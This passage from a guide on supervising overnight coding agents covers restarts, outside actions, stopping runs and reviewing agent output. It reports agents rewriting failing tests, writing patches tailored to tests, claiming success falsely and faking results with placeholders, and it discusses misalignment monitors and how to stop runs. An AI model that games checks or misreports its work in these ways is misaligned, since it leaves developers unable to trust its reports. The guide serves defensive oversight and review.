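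Shen and colleagues found that this kind of mistake usually comes early. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded. The largest drop in its success rate came a median of 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, the drop came at or before the first edit, usually while the agent was only reading files. A checkpoint saved after the first edit will therefore often contain the wrong diagnosis.

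Using the researchers' measurements to choose when to restart raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Of 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. The gain was smaller for a weaker agent.

But the measurements took an average of 331 reruns for each failed run, too many for any team to do overnight. The methods that needed less compute reduced expected success. Restarting where a judge model placed the first mistake lowered it by three to eight percentage points, and restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by seven. Both methods discarded runs that would have succeeded. The main agent was a 27-billion-parameter open model with its thinking mode off, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger agents.

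The harness should restart only after a strong signal, such as 45 minutes without progress, and it shouldn't try to find the exact step where things went wrong. It can restore the files to the last checkpoint that passed its tests and give a fresh session the original brief and the output of the failed test, but not the old plan. The new session should work out for itself which code the shop uses. If it gets stuck in the same place, a third attempt is unlikely to be worth the money, and the harness should leave that part of the job until morning.

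Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent repeat actions outside the workspace. Suppose an agent handles refunds and the harness saves a checkpoint at 1:00. At 1:10 the agent refunds Mr O'Brien $30, and at 1:20 a fault sends the run back to the checkpoint. The restored agent has no record of the refund, so it pays him again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a restore.

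To prevent this, the harness needs a separate record of outside actions, which stays intact when a checkpoint is restored. Before the agent continues, the harness gives it every entry made since the checkpoint and refuses to repeat those actions. Another option is to hold emails and payments in an outbox until the work has passed its checks. If the run goes back to a checkpoint before then, the harness can discard them unsent.

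### Undoing outside effects and stopping

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it did elsewhere. In the simulated company, restoring the waiting agent would have left its chat account renamed to "Alex Turner", and someone would have had to change the name back separately.

Some effects are easy to reverse, like a renamed account, but others can only be offset by a further action, which engineers call compensation. Examples are a new charge to recover a mistaken refund or a second email that corrects the first. Compensation can fail or bother a customer a second time, so it needs the same checks as the original action. The brief should list a way to undo each outside action it permits. If there isn't one, the agent should prepare the action and leave it for a person to carry out.

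Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitor it offers developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and advises against automatically retrying a stopped job. Automatic stopping works only with some types of connection between the developer's software and the model. Others only produce alerts, and one common type isn't covered by this monitor. A team should test the stop, like any other limit, before relying on it.

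The harness should stop the whole run in any of these cases:

- The log or the monitor is no longer working.
- The agent has used access that the brief didn't give it.
- An outside action has an unknown result, and later work depends on it.
- The same fault has returned after a restart, and no independent work remains.

Commands the model started may still be running after its session ends. To stop a run, the harness has to end the session and those processes, stop any other agents the run launched and withdraw the run's credentials. It should leave the files as they are, because cleaning them up could destroy evidence of what happened.

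Most stopped runs can wait until morning. The harness should wake someone only if waiting would make things worse, for example if customers can't place orders, data is still disappearing or a password has leaked. Either way, whoever responds needs to know which signal stopped the run, where the last good checkpoint is, what the agent changed outside the workspace and what they need to decide.

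## Checking the finished work before it is accepted

The morning after the first invoice run, the developer found a pull request, a list of passing tests and a message that the job was done, but Mr O'Brien still couldn't download his invoice. The acceptance check, the test or review that finished work must pass before anyone uses it, is the last chance to find such a mistake before a customer does.

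### Why passing tests can mislead

Tests are good evidence if someone other than the agent wrote them and the agent couldn't change them. If one model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Wang and colleagues' *Position* paper points out that such tests are not independent evidence, so the developer has to check the tests as well as the code.

An agent can also rewrite an existing test that its code fails. *RepoRescue* (2026) measured this on 193 software projects with compatibility problems. GPT-5.2, working through Codex, appeared to repair 100 of them, and GLM-5, working through Claude Code, appeared to repair 99. When the researchers ignored any edits to tests, GPT-5.2 kept 96 of its successes. The four models that worked through Claude Code lost between 38% and 53% of theirs, so GLM-5 can have kept no more than about 61. Some of the altered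 tests may have needed an update, but the GPT-5.2 agent clearly performed better than the GLM-5 agent, despite their similar initial results.

Locking the tests during the run seems to work better than discarding test edits afterwards. An agent running on Kimi repaired 41.5% of the projects with the tests locked. The four models in Claude Code could each have scored at most about 32% once the researchers ignored test edits. An agent apparently puts more effort into the code when it can't change the tests.

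Even with locked tests, an agent can write code that satisfies the test without solving the problem. In the invoice job, it could remove the apostrophe only when the customer is called O'Brien, which would leave Ms D'Angelo without her invoice. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes similar fixes for crashes in an operating system's kernel. Some patches made a function return early so that the crashing line never ran. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one, so the system kept running with wrong data. The best protection is to keep some acceptance tests where the agent can't read them. When METR reviewed agents' work by hand in August 2025, it found no answers tailored to the tests, because the agents had never seen them.

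Invented results are harder to count. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with coding agents and describes a journal app that was supposed to summarise the user's entries. The agent used a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so every request failed and the app displayed a fixed sentence about having had a good day. DAPLab gives examples but no rates.

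*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, comes closest to measuring how often agents' claims hold up. In a pilot, an agent re-ran some of the fixes that projects had rejected. The claimed speed-up reappeared in a quarter of them and failed to appear in more than half. Most of those failures came from workloads that the agent had built itself, so some of the original claims may have been true under other conditions. The evidence for accepted fixes was also thin, because in most cases the tests that came with them passed on the old, slow code too.

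False claims of completion do have a measured rate, the 26% of failed coding runs in which Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success.

### Testing the tests

New tests for a bug should fail on the code as it was before the fix. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to grade agents' tests, and a harness can apply it automatically in any project. The rule would have exposed most of the tests in the accepted speed fixes, but not the mistake in the invoice job. The old copy in "legacy" had the same bug, so the agent's test failed before the edit and passed after it.

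Reading the agent's tests is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions paired with assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that the result must meet. Language models had written the assertions, and some were wrong. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain language didn't help overall, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

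The assertions came from older models, and people may do better with code they know well. Still, running a test against deliberately broken code is safer than judging the test by reading it. The harness can make several copies of the fixed program, introduce one mistake into each, and run the new tests on all of them. If the tests pass on every copy, they don't catch any of those mistakes.

### The gap between passing and usable

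Code can pass good tests and still not be fit to use. METR first examined this problem in August 2025 with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

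All four pull requests that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one still didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

In March, METR (2026) followed this with a much larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 agent pull requests from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality,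 damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do, and suggests that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

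FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, measures the same gap with current models. Maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also decided which faults would stop them from accepting a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for qualities such as readable code.

One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocking fault.

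Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks and more attention to requirements a developer would expect an agent to infer. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should check whether the same bug exists elsewhere. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic's November 10 announcement of Fable 5.2, as reported in IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*.

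| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, but the share of its solutions that were good enough to merge may be higher, because a solution without blocking faults can still lose points for style. At most about half of its solutions therefore had a blocking fault. The requests were deliberately short, so a detailed brief should produce better results.

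Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. In *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), it calls an earlier version of FrontierCode its "proprietary benchmark" and invites readers to try Devin. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then learn the answers, but keeping them secret makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The research group Epoch AI lists scores for the previous version on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, but it takes them from Cognition.

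In the *Position* paper, Wang and colleagues gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, agents' bug fixes that had passed every test, together with the human fix for each bug. In 57% of the cases, both models judged that the software would behave differently with the agent's fix than with the human one. Some of those fixes may still be acceptable, because a bug report often leaves details open and the models had to treat the human version as correct. But a reviewer would want to know that around 20% of all the fixes left out something the human version did, and that more than 10% changed something unrelated.

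Newer models still fall short in some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### A separate evaluator

A second agent can look for such problems before a person spends time on them. Anthropic's system had a planner, a generator (the coding agent) and an evaluator. The evaluator used a browser-control tool to click through the running application as a customer would, and also checked the database and the interfaces that other programs use. It then graded the work on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score was too low, the work failed and the generator received a list of faults.

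Anthropic tried a later version of the system with Opus 4.6 on a program for composing music in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found faults that a screenshot would not have shown. In its first review, it praised the program's appearance but reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

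Agents judge their own work leniently, even when tests could show whether it is correct, probably in part because their earlier reasoning is still in the context window. An evaluator with a fresh context should therefore, like a run-time monitor, work from the brief, the changes and a running copy of the product rather than the first agent's account of its work.

An evaluator can be too lenient even when it is separate from the generator. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then concluded they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. The developer read its logs for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before its grades seemed reasonable. He found correcting the evaluator much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even the improved evaluator missed bugs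 in less obvious features, and it couldn't judge how the music sounded because Claude can't hear.

A team can measure how far to trust an evaluator by testing it on work that people have already judged. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested an AI judge on 292 human-labelled attempts to combine conflicting changes to the same code. The judge accepted none of the bad attempts but rejected about 35% of the good ones. That balance is sensible for an overnight run, because a wrong rejection takes a few minutes to review, while a wrongly accepted change can reach customers. However, the judge could compare each attempt with the original developer's solution, which isn't available for new work.

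The team can run its own version of this test by mixing faulty changes from its history with sound ones. If the evaluator rejects 60 out of 60 faulty changes, its miss rate on similar faults is probably below 5%. A model upgrade is a good time to repeat the test and check whether the evaluator is still necessary. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could do some tasks reliably without an evaluator, so the extra review only added cost, but the evaluator still helped with the most difficult parts.

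### Whether agent code is worse once people use it

None of this shows that agents write worse code than people do. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan examined 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, including 4,027 by human developers in projects that also used agents. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days to see how many the projects reverted, meaning that someone undid the change:

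| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Human developers | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human ones. Revert rates for the other three agents didn't differ clearly from the human rate. Patterns associated with security problems appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's.

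These results are good evidence that agent code is not always worse, but they are a poor guide to which agent to buy. Developers chose which agent to use for each task, so Codex may have received easier work. All of the products have also changed since July 2025. To identify reverts, Kraishan used the descriptions of later changes to one file per pull request. This method would miss reverts that the descriptions didn't mention.

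A project can also repair a faulty change without undoing it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The odds that a change needed a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. In 69.6% of cases, the agent that made the original change also wrote the fix. Agents' mistakes may therefore be more frequent but easier to repair than the revert rates suggest, although an agent's fix needs checking too.

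Neither study shows what happens when nobody reviews the code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer handled both the review and any corrections. A person had therefore probably already removed some faults from many of the changes that Kraishan and Barnett followed, so a team that accepts an agent's work unread shouldn't expect the same revert rate.

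### Two hours for a night's work

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. After they introduced coding agents, code volume rose 30%, but the time from submitting a change to merging it rose 49%. The share of submissions that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and the companies didn't complete noticeably more planned work. Open-source maintainers have similar problems, and three in four now use AI tools to help vet submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

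A developer with limited time shouldn't simply start at the top of the list. Suppose a run has left 110 separate changes to the web shop and one person has two hours to review them:

| Time | Task |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Read the open questions, the actions with uncertain results and any changes to tests |
| 10 minutes | Try the main features in a running copy of the shop |
| 50 minutes | Read the 10 riskiest changes in full, at five minutes each |
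| 40 minutes | Read 20 of the other 100 changes, chosen at random, at two minutes each |
| 10 minutes | Decide what to accept and record the defects |

The automatic checks and the evaluator should finish before the developer arrives, so that the developer doesn't spend any of the two hours on work that has already been rejected.

The risk of a change depends mainly on how hard it would be to undo and how many people or other parts of the program it could affect:

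| | Limited reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | New wording on a help page: include in the sample | A new layout for every page: try it, then release it to a few customers first |
| **Hard to undo** | A script that deletes one customer's old invoices: read in full | A new way of storing payments: read first, and have a person carry out the final step |

The harness can do most of the ranking from a list of sensitive files, such as those for payments, logins, database structure and code that many features share. Changes to the tests or to the harness's own settings also belong near the top. The agent shouldn't do the ranking, because if it has misunderstood a change, it will probably misjudge the risk too. If there are more risky changes than the developer can read that day, the unread ones should stay out of the shop until the developer has read them.

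The remaining 100 changes are a matter of sampling. If five of them are bad, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of the five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%.

The first fraction, 80/100, is the chance that the first bad change is among the 80 unread ones. The second, 79/99, is the chance that the next one is too, and so on for all five. A larger sample reduces the risk, but slowly:

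| Changes read, out of 100 | Chance of missing all five bad ones | Chance of missing a single bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 90% |
| 20 | 32% | 80% |
| 30 | 16% | 70% |
| 50 | 3% | 50% |

These figures optimistically assume that the reader recognises every bad change. If the reader notices only half of the bad changes in the sample, which is roughly the accuracy Kaufman and Murali found for incorrect assertions, the chance of finding none of the five rises from 32% to 59%.

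Sampling is useful for detecting widespread faults but poor at finding a single dangerous one, so the riskiest changes need a full reading. If a developer samples 20 of 100 changes and all 20 are good, as many as 12 of the 100 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 is bad, the best estimate is that four of the 80 unread changes are also bad. The developer should then hold back the whole batch, work out what the fault looks like, and have a program or a fresh agent search the other changes for it.

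A computer should pick the sample, since people tend to choose changes that are short or familiar. If several agents worked on the job, it makes sense to draw a few changes from each, because one session with a mistaken plan may have caused most of the faults. But when 200 edits should all follow the same pattern, as in the library upgrade, a program can set aside those that match it exactly and leave only the exceptions for the developer to read.

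The amount the developer can review also limits the next run. If two hours are enough to review about 100 ordinary changes and ten risky ones, a run that produces twice as many creates a backlog. Starting another run before the backlog is reviewed makes this worse, because the new changes may depend on earlier ones that the developer later rejects.

### The record for the next run

Each defect is evidence about the set-up as well as the code. The developer should record what was wrong, where the mistake entered the run and which check should have caught it. For the invoice job, the record might look like this:

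| Defect | Where it entered | Check that should have caught it | Change before the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr O'Brien still can't download his invoice | Step 2, when the agent opened the file in "legacy" | A download from the running shop | Refuse edits outside "billing" |
| Receipts have the same apostrophe bug | The brief, which mentioned only invoices | A search for similar code | Ask for a list of every place with the same bug |
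| A new test also passes on the old code | The session that wrote the test | A run of the new tests on the old code | Add this step to the automatic checks |
| Mr O'Brien received two emails | A retry after a timeout | A comparison with the email service's log | Attach an identifier to every email |

The second column takes the most work, because the developer has to trace the defect back through the trajectory to the step where it began. An evaluator can suggest the step, but the developer should confirm it in the log. Without this column, the team might respond to the first defect by asking for more tests, but the agent would probably have written those for the wrong file too.

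Defects that appear weeks later belong in the same record, so the team needs to keep the logs long enough to trace them. Ninety days, the period Kraishan used for reverts, is a reasonable minimum.
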